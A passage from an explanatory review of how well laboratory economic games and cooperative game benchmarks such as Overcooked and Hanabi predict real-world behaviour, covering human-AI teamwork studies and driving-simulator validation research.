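| Trust | One player sends any part of £10; the other receives three times as much and may return some | Senders chose everything from £0 to £10; nearly half the receivers returned nothing |
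| Public goods | Four players each put any part of £10 into a fund, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally | 21% put in nothing and 21% put in everything |

In the public goods game, a player gets back only 50p of each pound they put in. If all four put in everything, they end up with £20 each. If one keeps their £10 while the others put in everything, that player ends up with £25 and the others with £15 each. Someone who cared only about money would put nothing in the fund and give nothing in the dictator game. Economists use the term "social preferences" for the motives that lead people to give money anyway.

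### Why a laboratory might change how people act

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argue that people may be much less generous in markets than in these games. In their model, a person who takes action a gets a total benefit of

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the effect on the person's wealth, and v is the amount at stake. M is the moral cost or benefit, which also depends on social norms (n) and on how closely others are watching (s). A laboratory can change v, n and s, so people may act differently there even if their values stay the same.

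Players know that a researcher is recording what they do. In one dictator experiment, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of their $10. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did, although later experiments cast doubt on that result.

List also compared how sports-card dealers behaved in a laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, buyers offered various prices for a card, and dealers who got a better offer tended to supply a better card, though nothing obliged them to. At the show, buyers sent by List made similar offers to dealers who didn't know about the experiment. Those dealers supplied better cards for higher offers when their reputation was at risk, but a higher price brought little or no improvement when they thought that the buyer couldn't get the card graded or probably wouldn't come back.

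The evidence on stakes is mixed. In one study, raising the amount in the dictator game from $10 to $100 lowered the median gift from 40% to 20%. Another found no visible difference between stakes of $10 and $40.

The people who volunteer for experiments may also be unusual. Some dealers who turned down List's laboratory session unknowingly took part at the card show, where they were less generous than the dealers who had accepted. There were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance, and not all studies suggest that volunteers are especially generous. In one study, students who played the dictator game during a class gave more than students who had volunteered.

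Small changes in a game's wording can greatly affect how people play. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other, cooperation varied widely depending on whether the experimenter called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. The available choices also affect behavior. People give little in a dictator game if the rules also let them take money from the other player, and many will pay to avoid playing.

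Players also bring their own ideas, which the experimenter can't control. When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, the results differed greatly. The Orma of Kenya recognized the public goods game as similar to the *harambee*, a collection households make for a new school or road, and gave generously.

Finally, a laboratory session rarely lasts more than a few hours. In a field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder at first, but after a few hours they did no more than the other workers.

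Levitt and List think laboratories can also understate kindness, since people are probably more generous to their family and friends than to an anonymous stranger in an experiment. They expect behavior in the laboratory to differ most from behavior outside it in games with a strong moral side. When a choice has no moral side, their model assumes that people just try to make the most money.

### Camerer's reply

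The economist Colin Camerer answered these critics in 2011. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, quote his main argument that almost none of the features they criticize is a necessary part of a laboratory experiment. Researchers can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or describe a realistic situation. The exception is that, in the United States at least, participants must know that someone is studying them.

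Camerer also doubted that being watched matters much. He argued that it would matter only if players agreed on what the experimenter wants and were willing to give up money to provide it. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, points out that players don't have to agree. Suppose nobody wants to give anything, but 40% of players think the experimenter expects them to give half and the other 60% think the experimenter expects them to give nothing. If they all try to please the experimenter, the average gift will be 20% and will look like generosity.

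The same paper reports that, apart from the card dealers, Camerer found six studies that closely matched a laboratory task with a field setting, and only one clearly showed a difference. Of more than 20 looser comparisons, two gave very different results in the two settings.

These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on how one counts uncertain cases. Camerer seems to have counted a study as agreement if it showed no statistically significant difference, and small studies often miss real differences. In one of the six, people cheated more in the field than in the laboratory, but the published article gave no significance test. The student paper tested the difference using the study's data and found it significant. A similar check found a significant difference between the laboratory and the card show. If both count as disagreements, the number of disagreements among the seven closely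 matched studies rises from one to three.

Camerer reanalysed the card data too, and found no significant difference between the laboratory and the card show in how strongly dealers from outside the area responded to price. Al-Ubaydli and List reply that his results match those List had published. Both could be right, because the data could show a clear effect of price in the laboratory and no detectable effect at the card show, yet be too noisy to show that the two effects differ.

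By 2013 the disagreement had narrowed. Al-Ubaydli and List say the original criticism concerned precise amounts, such as the claim that 63% of people are strongly altruistic, and not the direction of effects. They still object that an experiment measures a treatment's effect only on people who agreed to take part, who may respond differently from those who stayed away. In a study of 892 economics students, those who came to a laboratory session spent less money, worked fewer hours and were more interested in economics than those who didn't. Al-Ubaydli and List add that selection has not made much difference in their own field research.

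### The same people in games and outside them

A group playing a game and a group observed outside it can give the same amount on average even if the people who are generous in the game are not the ones who are generous elsewhere. To find out whether the game predicts what individuals do, researchers have to observe the same people in both settings.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people, mostly current and former University of London students, for three sessions in one week. In the first, participants answered 20 questions about past good deeds, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. In the second, they played seven rounds of the games described above, including some in which everyone responded to the same offer. The third session was a decoy task about consumer products. Afterwards the researchers paid each person £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had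 change, and let them leave one at a time. Outside, each person met a research assistant with one of five requests:

| Request | People asked | Agreed or gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two large, light boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

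Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight kinds of game decision with six outcomes, the five in the table and one that combined the three requests for money. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, a correlation of 0.54 between how much people sent in the trust game and how much they gave to the children's charity. They think this was probably luck, since two or three of 48 correlations would be significant by chance even if the games predicted nothing.

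With about 50 people per request, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. A correlation of 0.14 among 50 people has a 95% interval of about −0.14 to 0.40. Even so, if all 48 true correlations had been 0.14, about eight should have been significant. The 48 results overlap too much to make this comparison conclusive, but they make it unlikely that the games strongly predicted these acts.

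The final version of the study, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), adds a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier research. According to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023), only 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour in the meta-analysis were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of that size means that how people played explains about 2% of the variation in what they do outside the laboratory. The true average may be even lower, because most of the earlier studies compared one game with one kind of behaviour, and such a study is less likely to be published if it finds no link.

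### Noisy acts and the wrong comparisons

The low correlations may partly reflect poor measurement of how people behave outside the games. Whether someone gives a pound to a collector can depend on whether they are late for a train, so a single donation is a poor measure of how generous they usually are. Unreliable measures push correlations towards zero. If the game decision had a reliability of 0.6 and the donation 0.3 (invented but plausible values), a true correlation of 0.33 would appear as 0.14. The request to carry boxes was especially uninformative because only six people refused.

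Noise is probably only part of the explanation, though. Two-thirds of the correlations between different game decisions were significant, so the games were measuring something fairly consistent. The 20 questions about past behaviour should also be much less noisy than a single donation, although people may flatter themselves when they answer. Yet only three of the eight game decisions correlated significantly with the total score on those questions, and none of these correlations was above 0.2.

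Another objection is that the researchers compared the games with the wrong behaviour, since nobody designed the dictator game to predict who will lend a phone. This objection is hard to assess because economists rarely specify in advance what a game should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) points out that researchers can dismiss a missing correlation by saying the game was never about that behaviour, and can justify almost any correlation they find with an analogy.

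Navarro-Martinez and Pirla tried to establish what economists do expect of these games. They reviewed 52 articles from leading journals that used the games without field data, and found that 34 linked them to at least one real setting. The most common were social and household life (32% of the 34), political and social issues (26%), the design of pay and penalties (24%), charity (21%) and labour relations (18%). Some of the links are surprising, such as one article's link between the trust game and people's choice of tattoos and piercings.

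They then used a language model to review 433 articles from other journals and asked 90 economists which settings fitted each game best. In slides about the project, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla combine all these sources into one ranking, which puts social and household life first, charity second, political and social issues third, and group and team dynamics fourth. The sources agreed only moderately. The correlation between the economists' ratings and how often the articles mentioned a setting was 0.49 for the leading journals and 0.39 for the others.

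The ranking reflects what economists expect, which could be wrong. But it weakens the objection that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez chose irrelevant behaviour, because three of their five requests were for donations, and charity ranks near the top. Teamwork would be a more relevant comparison for working with AI partners, and economists link it mainly with the public goods game.

Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested whether a game predicts behavior better when it more closely resembles the situation outside it. They changed the dictator game step by step to resemble a charity collection. The recipient became someone in real need, players earned the money they divided, and they gave it face to face. Each participant later met a charity collector in a university square, and some weeks afterwards received an email about volunteering. As the game became more like the collection, it predicted donations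 to the collector much better, but its predictions of who would look at the information about volunteering did not improve. Making a game more like a particular situation can therefore improve its predictions for that situation, but the improvement may not extend even to another way of helping a charity.

### Forests and fisheries

Some of the best evidence that people behave in economic games as they do outside them comes from groups who share a natural resource. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each managed a forest (*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, 2010). Members played a public goods game in which they could make their contribution depend on what the other player gave. About a third were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the other player did. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators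 had more young trees per hectare, which the study used as a measure of forest health. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling for people who took too much wood.

*A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) found a similar link among Brazilians who fish for a living. Those who contributed more in a public goods game used nets with a wider mesh and shrimp traps with larger holes, which let young fish and shrimp escape. This makes the day's catch smaller but leaves more for everyone later.

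Two differences may explain why these studies succeeded where the London one failed. In both the game and their daily work, the players could take more now at their neighbours' expense. The outcomes were also much less noisy than a single donation, because the state of a forest reflects the actions of many people over years, and someone who buys a net uses it every day. However, the forest study can't show whether the willingness to cooperate came before the good management. People in a well-run group may learn to expect cooperation and then play the game accordingly.

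Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, found the opposite when they turned fishing itself into the game. They put hobby fishermen at a Dutch trout pond into groups and paid them so that each group earned more if its members caught fewer fish. People usually cooperate to some extent under such incentives in a laboratory, but the fishermen showed no sign of cooperating. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and found that neither the type of person nor the location explained the result, because the same kind of people cooperated in an ordinary laboratory game, even when they played it at the pond. The activity made the difference, as people who were actually fishing kept trying to catch fish.

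This result suggests that a game with the same incentives as a real task may not predict how people behave in that task. The payments at the pond had the same structure as those in the laboratory game, but people behaved differently because the activity was different. People could likewise divide the work differently in a cooking game and a real kitchen, even if both reward the same division of labour.

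### Games in which everyone wants the same thing

All the games so far set a player's own interest against someone else's. Coordination games are difficult for another reason, which the weakest-link game shows clearly. Each player secretly chooses an effort level, and the payoff is

2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

If ten players all choose 10, each earns 20 − 10 = 10. If one of them drops to 3, that player earns 6 − 3 = 3 instead of 10, and the other nine each earn 6 − 10 = −4, so nobody gains by slacking. The crew preparing an aeroplane faces a similar problem, because refuelling quickly doesn't get the plane out sooner if the baggage is late.

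Any effort level can be stable if everyone chooses it. If all ten players choose 5, each earns 5. A player who alone switched to 6 would earn 10 − 6 = 4, and one who alone switched to 4 would earn 8 − 4 = 4. The best choice therefore depends on what the player expects the others to choose, and very little on how kind the player is.

Group size makes a large difference. Suppose everyone will choose either 10 or 3. Choosing 3 earns 3 for certain. Choosing 10 earns 10 if all the others do the same and −4 if anyone doesn't, so it is better on average only if the chance that all the others choose 10 is above 50%. With one partner, a player has to be just over 50% confident that the partner will choose 10. With nine partners who decide independently, the player has to be about 93% confident in each one, because 0.93⁹ is about 0.52.

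Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran the best-known experiment with this kind of game, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each of ten rounds, players chose a number from 1 to 7. Payoffs took the form above, plus a fixed amount so that no one could lose money. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice always ended at 1, the worst outcome for the group. Most pairs who stayed together settled on 7, the best outcome.

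Levitt and List's main criticism applies less here, because players have little moral reason to choose a high number, so being watched or wanting to seem generous should affect them less. Their point about what players bring with them matters more. Colleagues who have worked together for years can talk and know how reliable the others are, while strangers in a laboratory have to guess. The same person could sensibly choose 10 with colleagues and 1 with strangers, so behaviour in the game might predict behaviour at work poorly even if that person's preferences never changed.

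The average correlation of 0.14 comes from games about generosity and trust, so it doesn't measure how well coordination games predict behaviour outside the laboratory. A study could test this directly by having airport ground crews play the weakest-link game and comparing their choices with how often their flights leave on time. The results would be more relevant to Overcooked than those of donation experiments.

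### What carries over to games with AI partners

A game can still be good at ranking AI agents even if individuals' behavior in it correlates weakly with their behavior outside it. To compare two agents, a researcher only needs to know which one does better on average across many players, and laboratory experiments are fairly good at finding the direction of an effect. For example, if most people find it easier to work with an agent that gets out of their way, that agent may rank first both in the game and at home, even if the people most annoyed by a clumsy agent differ between the two settings.

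The card dealers show how this can still go wrong. In the laboratory, a higher price brought a better card, but this effect largely disappeared at the show. An agent's score could similarly fail to carry over if it depends on people's willingness to put up with the agent. The players who worked around stubborn self-play agents in the study by Carroll and colleagues knew that researchers would see the results. Someone cooking dinner at home might have less patience. A game with human players may therefore overrate stubborn agents compared with considerate ones, which is the reverse of the likely error when testing with human proxies.

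Another weakness is that participants don't know what to expect from their partner. Most meet the agent for the first time in the study and play with it for a few minutes, so they have to guess what it will do, like the strangers in the weakest-link game. A person who has used the same assistant for six months knows what it is likely to get wrong. An agent with odd but consistent habits could do badly in the study and well after months of use, while one that makes a good first impression could turn out to be unreliable.

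The evidence on generosity is more relevant to customer service tests than to Overcooked. A real customer may want a refund that the shop's policy forbids, and might exaggerate or lie to the shop's agent to get it. A paid role-player gains nothing from the refund, so a test with role-players could fail to reveal that an agent is easy to deceive.

Absolute amounts are unlikely to carry over from any of these games, because how long players will wait for a slow partner, how many mistakes they will forgive and what share of the work they will do all depend on what the task is worth to them. Researchers could find out which differences matter by changing one feature at a time, as Stoop and colleagues did at the trout pond. For example, one study could let people play with the same agents for weeks, and another could let them cook a meal they want.

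## What the games leave out of working with AI

The fourth premise is that the features a game leaves out don't change how agents rank. Overcooked leaves out most of what happens when people use AI, but the premise can still be true, because a missing feature changes the ranking only if it affects some agents more than others.

Suppose agent A finishes 80 of 100 jobs in a game and agent B finishes 70. In an office, interruptions leave each agent with 15 fewer finished jobs, so A finishes 65 and B finishes 55. The game scores were too high for both agents but ranked them correctly. Without the interruptions, suppose A makes five serious mistakes per 100 jobs and B makes one, and repairing a mistake takes as long as c jobs. After subtracting repair time, A's output is 80 − 5c jobs and B's is 70 − c. In the game, c is close to zero and A does better, but B does better when c is above 2.5. If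 c is 4, A's output is 60 jobs and B's is 66.

A feature that the game leaves out generally reverses the ranking of two agents only if its effects on them differ by more than the gap between their game scores. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test at least two agents, each with and without the feature. Many experiments test only one agent, so they can show that a feature matters but not that it changes the ranking.

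The table compares a game of Overcooked with a typical deployment, in which a programmer at an online shop uses a coding agent to maintain the payment system.

| Feature | A game of Overcooked | A programmer with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The players can't send messages | The programmer describes the problem in words, and the agent can ask questions or propose a plan |
| Goals | Both players want soup and get the same points for it | The programmer may not know exactly what they want until they see a first version |
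| Time together | Often about a minute per game, with an unfamiliar partner | Months, during which the programmer learns what the agent is good at and the developer updates it |
| Roles | Both cooks have the same six actions | The programmer assigns the work, checks it and can stop the agent |
| Choice | The player has to finish the game with the partner provided | The programmer can switch to another agent or write the code by hand |
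| Mistakes | A misplaced onion costs a few seconds | A faulty change could charge customers twice |

### Conversation and stated plans

Overcooked players have to guess each other's plans. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) describe an agent that has learned to expect onions from its right and may not react properly when a person brings them from the left. If the two could talk, the person could tell the agent where the onions would come from. An agent that guesses badly but follows instructions well could therefore rank below other agents in Overcooked but above them in an office.

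In one experiment, though, teams performed worst when the person and the AI could message each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers in a kitchen game with an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini. Messages could go in both directions, one direction or neither. Most participants found talking a burden, and they relied more on what the agent did than on what it wrote. The researchers also tested the agent with and without the ability to reason about what its partner was thinking. People felt that they and the agent understood each other better when it had this ability. Team performance was about the same with both versions, so there was no clear ranking for conversation to change.

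Players who type during a cooking game have less time to cook, whereas a programmer usually gives instructions before the work starts. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested conversation both before and during play, though in a very different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other got nothing. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average. People who played against GPT-5.2 without talking cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the match raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%.

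Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough because the AI nearly always started by cooperating and rarely defected first, so the players had little to renegotiate. Later conversations might matter more with a less reliable agent. The experiment shows that conversation can have a large effect, but because it used only one AI, it doesn't show that conversation would change a ranking of AIs.

### Goals that differ or are unclear

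Games with a shared score also can't show what people do when they can gain at an AI's expense. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, had Americans play one round of a game with either a person or an AI. In their version of the trust game, the first player can either stop, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how many cooperated.

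| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

The Americans took advantage of the AI more often than they did of a person, although they did not distrust it. In the trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% who expected this of a person. In another of the experiments, people who had exploited a kind partner felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI.

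The exception was Stag Hunt, where the gap between 86% and 80% was not statistically significant. In that game, both players get 100 points if they cooperate, and a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, so nobody gains by letting down a cooperative partner. The same is true of Overcooked, so it is unlikely to reveal that people exploit an agent.

In Japan, neither gap was statistically significant, but second players in the trust game still cooperated with the AI 10 percentage points less often than with a human, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Karpus and colleagues' conclusion that exploitation of AI is absent in Japan is therefore too strong. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger. In the trust game, the gap was significantly larger in the United States, and Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out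 of 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. An agent that works well in one country could therefore do worse in another.

Conversation may also change how people treat an AI. Anwar and Georgalos found that players who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a person, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The study had no pairs of people who played without talking, so it can't show whether conversation removed a reluctance to cooperate with the AI or there was none to begin with. Results also vary between studies without conversation. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) found almost equal cooperation with AI (49%) and people (52%), although participants who defected against an AI were more likely to be exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate.

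Differing goals could easily change how agents rank. An agent that always gives way might do very well in Overcooked, but a self-driving car that did the same might never get out of a side road. The experiments by Karpus and colleagues don't test this, because their AI players cooperated as often as people had in the same game. A direct test would compare a generous agent with a firm one, first in a game with a shared score and then in one where people can take advantage of generosity.

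Goals can also be unclear. Overcooked players know that they should deliver soup, but people seeking medical advice may not know which symptoms matter. The study by Bean, Payne and colleagues showed how much this can lower success, but it did not show whether the model that did best with a full description also did best with confused users.

### Working together for months

People get better at working with a partner over time, and a short game may end before that happens. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports two Overcooked studies in which players played several rounds. Pairs of people improved, but people paired with an AI performed at about the same level throughout, even as the division of work between them changed. Two people have to develop a shared strategy as they play, while a trained agent already has its own when the game starts.

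*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a person had to do all the adapting. In Coordination Ring, a player tried to pass onions across the central counter, but an agent published by Carroll and colleagues froze for about 80% of the remaining game, and the team scored zero. When the player instead walked clockwise like the agent, the team scored 40.

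Paleja and colleagues then trained an agent that followed a tree of simple rules, such as what to do when a pot is full, and let some of the 50 participants edit the rules between rounds. These participants' teams improved over the rounds, which a single round would not have shown, and did better than teams that could read their agent's rules but not edit them. Teams whose agent had unreadable rules did better still. All the agents did worse than a simple hand-written strategy for working together.

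Even a session with several rounds is much shorter than months of work. *Out of sync* (2026) followed students who had an AI teammate for five weeks. The students judged its helpfulness by what it did in each session rather than by their earlier beliefs about AI. This is mildly encouraging for short tests, because it suggests that people's prior opinions of AI don't distort their judgments for long. But the paper also cites research which found that studies underestimate what people and AI can achieve together if the studies give people no chance to learn.

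AI systems can learn about their users too. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a research review, finds that adaptation mostly goes one way. People adapted to the AI in 12 of the reviewed works, the AI adapted to people in eight, and both adapted in only seven. According to the review, almost nobody measures whether adaptation improves results over time. Learning could change a ranking of agents quite quickly. If agent B's teams start 10 points behind agent A's but improve by 2 points more each week, they catch up after five weeks.

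### Unequal roles

In Overcooked neither cook is in charge, while a programmer decides what a coding agent should do. McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, on controllable agents, suggests how much being in charge matters to people. People could choose the settings of one version of the agent, see but not change those of a second, and not see those of a third. They rated each version on a 21-point scale after every round.

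At the same score, people rated the version of the agent they could control 1.55 points higher for effectiveness than the one with hidden settings. Each extra dish raised the rating by 1.25 points, so control raised it about as much as 1.2 extra dishes. Most people also chose the version they could control as their partner for the last round in each kitchen. They minded more when an agent ignored settings they had chosen than when it ignored settings chosen at random. All three versions came from the same trained agent, so an ordinary Overcooked leaderboard would not have shown these differences.

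In the two studies of control, by McDonald and Gonzalez and by Paleja and colleagues, people could influence the agent before or between rounds. The studies cover part of delegation, but they don't show what happens when people have to check finished work or stop an agent halfway. Checking and stopping could also change how agents rank. An agent that is right 90% of the time and explains its changes clearly may be more useful to a programmer than one that is right 93% of the time but whose work takes an hour to check.

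### Whether people would use the AI at all

Siu, Peña and colleagues showed in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021) that people may dislike an agent that scores well. They had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. One agent, SmartBot, followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned to play by the method Hu and colleagues designed for cooperation with strangers.

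SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly in their scores with people (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the learned agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with the learned agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Experienced players disliked the learned agent most. After it ignored several hints, one participant said they no longer saw the point of working with it.

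The study was small, and agents have changed since. In the larger Hanabi study from 2025, Siu and colleagues found that agents trained by off-belief learning, which discourages private codes, got some of the highest ratings. People therefore don't dislike learned agents in general. But the two agents that scored best on average with unrelated AI agents got low ratings. When an agent that moved at random is excluded, people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with this cross-play score and 0.20 with the team's own score. Including the random agent raises the second correlation to 0.35.

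In both Hanabi studies, people had to finish their games with an agent even if they disliked it. In the last round of McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment, people could choose between versions of the same agent, but they could not cook alone. Outside a study, people can stop using an agent altogether.

An agent's value depends on how much it helps people and how many of them keep using it. Suppose agent A saves its users ten hours a month but only 40% of people keep using it, while agent B saves seven hours and 80% keep using it. Averaged over everyone who tries them, A saves 4 hours a month per person and B saves 5.6. A test that requires everyone to use the agent would rank A first.

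### Mistakes that cost something

In principle, the penalty for mistakes can change which agent is best. OvercookedV2 penalizes wrong dishes, so a cook who ignores the partner and guesses the recipe earns nothing on average, and a cook who attends to the partner does better.

The 2025 Hanabi study has some indirect evidence on how people react to mistakes. Siu and colleagues gave players a button to press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. One obvious mistake is to discard a card the agent should know it could play. Apart from the random agent, the agents did this at most 0.5% of the time when they played with other AI agents, but it accounted for 13% of the button presses that followed a discard. The researchers estimate that when an agent makes this mistake one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating is 9 points lower on a scale from 0 to 35.

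That estimate goes beyond the data, because the agents differed by only about half a percentage point, which corresponds to 4 or 5 rating points. The correlation was also weak (−0.20), so other differences between the agents may explain much of the drop. The study also measured annoyance rather than damage. People may be annoyed by a clever move that looks foolish, and they may see nothing wrong with a coding agent's worst mistake until a customer complains.

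### Why researchers leave so much out

The experiments on exploiting AI show why a simple game can be useful. Karpus and colleagues considered two explanations for why people cooperate less with AI. People might expect an AI to be selfish, or they might exploit it because they expect it to cooperate. The researchers could tell these apart because they asked players what they expected and had them play a single round. In a longer game, people might also have cooperated to protect their reputation, which would have made the results harder to interpret. Stag Hunt helped to rule out a third explanation, that people just like to beat machines. In that game, a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 points and the partner gets none, but the player would have earned 100 by cooperating. Few people chose to defect in this way.

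Siu and colleagues defend Hanabi in a similar way. Players can barely communicate, so an agent's manner of speaking can't influence people's opinion of how it plays. But the researchers don't expect all their results to apply outside the game. They suggest that people may like a Hanabi partner that varies its actions, while factory workers may want a machine that does the same thing every time.

Leaving features out of a game helps researchers find causes, but the results are a poor basis for choosing an agent unless someone later puts the important features back. A field trial of AI at work includes most of these features at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed the result. Games let researchers add features one at a time, though this can mislead if the features affect each other, as conversation and the temptation to exploit an AI may do. Testing every combination of six features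 would take 64 versions of the game for each agent. A more practical approach would be to start with two agents that differ in an obvious way, such as a generous one and a firm one, and add the feature most likely to reverse their ranking.

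## Driving simulators compared with the road

Researchers can add features to a game to learn which ones change the ranking of agents, but they need a test in the real setting to learn whether the game includes enough of them. Driving researchers have run such tests since at least the 1970s. They use simulators to study distracted drivers without putting anyone in danger, and check the results by having people do the same tasks on real roads.

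### One route in two settings

Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015) ran a typical validation study, *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*. They wanted to know whether distractions affect speed in a simulator the same way they do on the road. Their simulator had a car seat, a steering wheel, pedals and three screens, and it didn't move.

1. They chose a route near The Hague with city streets, a motorway and a ring road, and copied its layout and road signs into the simulator.
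2. They had each person drive the route twice on the road and twice in the simulator.
3. On one stretch, people followed a paper map on one drive and a navigation system on the other. On another stretch, they answered questions by phone on one drive and had no extra task on the other.
4. They deleted traffic jams, roadworks, refuelling stops and simulated crashes from the recordings. Of the 21 people who started, they left out one who felt sick in the simulator and four whose road drives the equipment had failed to record. That left 16.
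5. They compared the speeds on straight stretches where drivers could choose how fast to go.

These are the average speeds in km/h for the stretch where people had to find their way:

| Setting | Navigation system | Paper map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 45.0 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| Simulator | 48.3 | 49.0 | 0.7 |

People drove about 2.5 km/h faster in the simulator, a statistically significant difference, so the simulator lacked absolute validity. Relative validity depends on how much the map changed people's speed in each setting, which the last column shows. The two effects differ by 2.5 − 0.7 = 1.8 km/h. This difference was not statistically significant, so Knapper and colleagues concluded that the simulator had relative validity.

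The simulator matched the road much better on wrong turns. With the map, people made an average of 1.50 wrong turns on the road and 1.44 in the simulator. With the navigation system, they averaged 0.13 on the road and made none in the simulator.

The two settings differed slightly, even in a study designed to match them. On the road, people always used the navigation system on the first drive and the map on the second, when they already knew the route a little. They also used a hands-free phone on the road but held the phone in the simulator, and two observers rode in the real car.

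### Why finding no difference proves little

A finding of no significant difference may just mean that the study was too small, as with Camerer's comparisons of the laboratory and the field. Groeger and Murphy point out the same problem for simulators. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval of −2.6 to 6.2 km/h for the difference between the map's effects in the simulator and on the road. The data are therefore compatible with the simulator showing no effect at all, or twice the effect seen on the road.

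With 16 people, a study has a little less than an even chance of detecting a difference half as large as the standard deviation between people. Some of the phone results came close to showing a significant difference between the simulator and the road, with p = 0.052 where the speed limit was 50 km/h and p = 0.075 where it was 100 km/h. If a larger study had found differences of the same size, the researchers would have had to conclude that the simulator lacked relative validity at those speed limits. Under the usual test, a simulator is therefore more likely to pass when fewer people take part.

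It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, and to call the two settings equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit were 2 km/h, the map result would fail. Anyone who tests a few AI agents both in a game and at work will face the same problem. With five agents, a finding of "no significant difference" between the two rankings would be almost no evidence that the rankings match.

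### Which measures carry over

*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019) covers 44 studies that compared a simulator directly with driving on a road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and neither in a third. The figure of half may be too high, because many of the studies probably treated a non-significant difference between simulator and road as evidence of validity.

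Average speed has a fairly good record for relative validity. Knapper and colleagues list 16 earlier studies, nearly all on speed, and count 11 as showing relative validity and four as not. Two of those four involved driving at night. In a third, people entered easy curves faster in the simulator than on the road and difficult curves more slowly, so adding a constant to the simulator speeds would not have corrected them. Absolute validity is much rarer. Groeger and Murphy describe an earlier review of 33 studies in which only six showed it, three of them for speed.

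The size of an effect often changes too. In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler tested a smartphone app that helps drivers with traffic lights. The app reduced speeding both in the simulator and on the road, but less on the road. *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation* (2025) says that effects are usually larger in simulators, and that results may need calibrating against real driving. This fits Kessler and Vesterlund's view that the direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size.

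### Whether expensive simulators do better

Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between how realistic a simulator was and how valid its results were. But simulators are hard to compare across studies because the studies also differ in their tasks, roads and drivers. In *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (2015), Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the same tasks to test five simulators at the carmaker Daimler.

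The researchers divided 310 people into six groups, one for each simulator and one for a real autobahn. Everyone followed a car travelling at 90 km/h and tried to stay 50 metres behind it while doing 20 short tasks on their own car's controls, such as tuning the radio, calling a contact or entering an address. The researchers measured how much each driver's car wandered within its lane, how much its distance from the car in front varied, and how long each task took. The table shows the kind of validity they attributed to each simulator.

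| Simulator | Wandering in the lane | Distance to the car ahead | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, mainly side to side | Absolute | Relative | Absolute |
| Moving, mainly forwards and back | Absolute | Relative | Absolute |
| Fixed, 220° view | Relative | Relative | Absolute |
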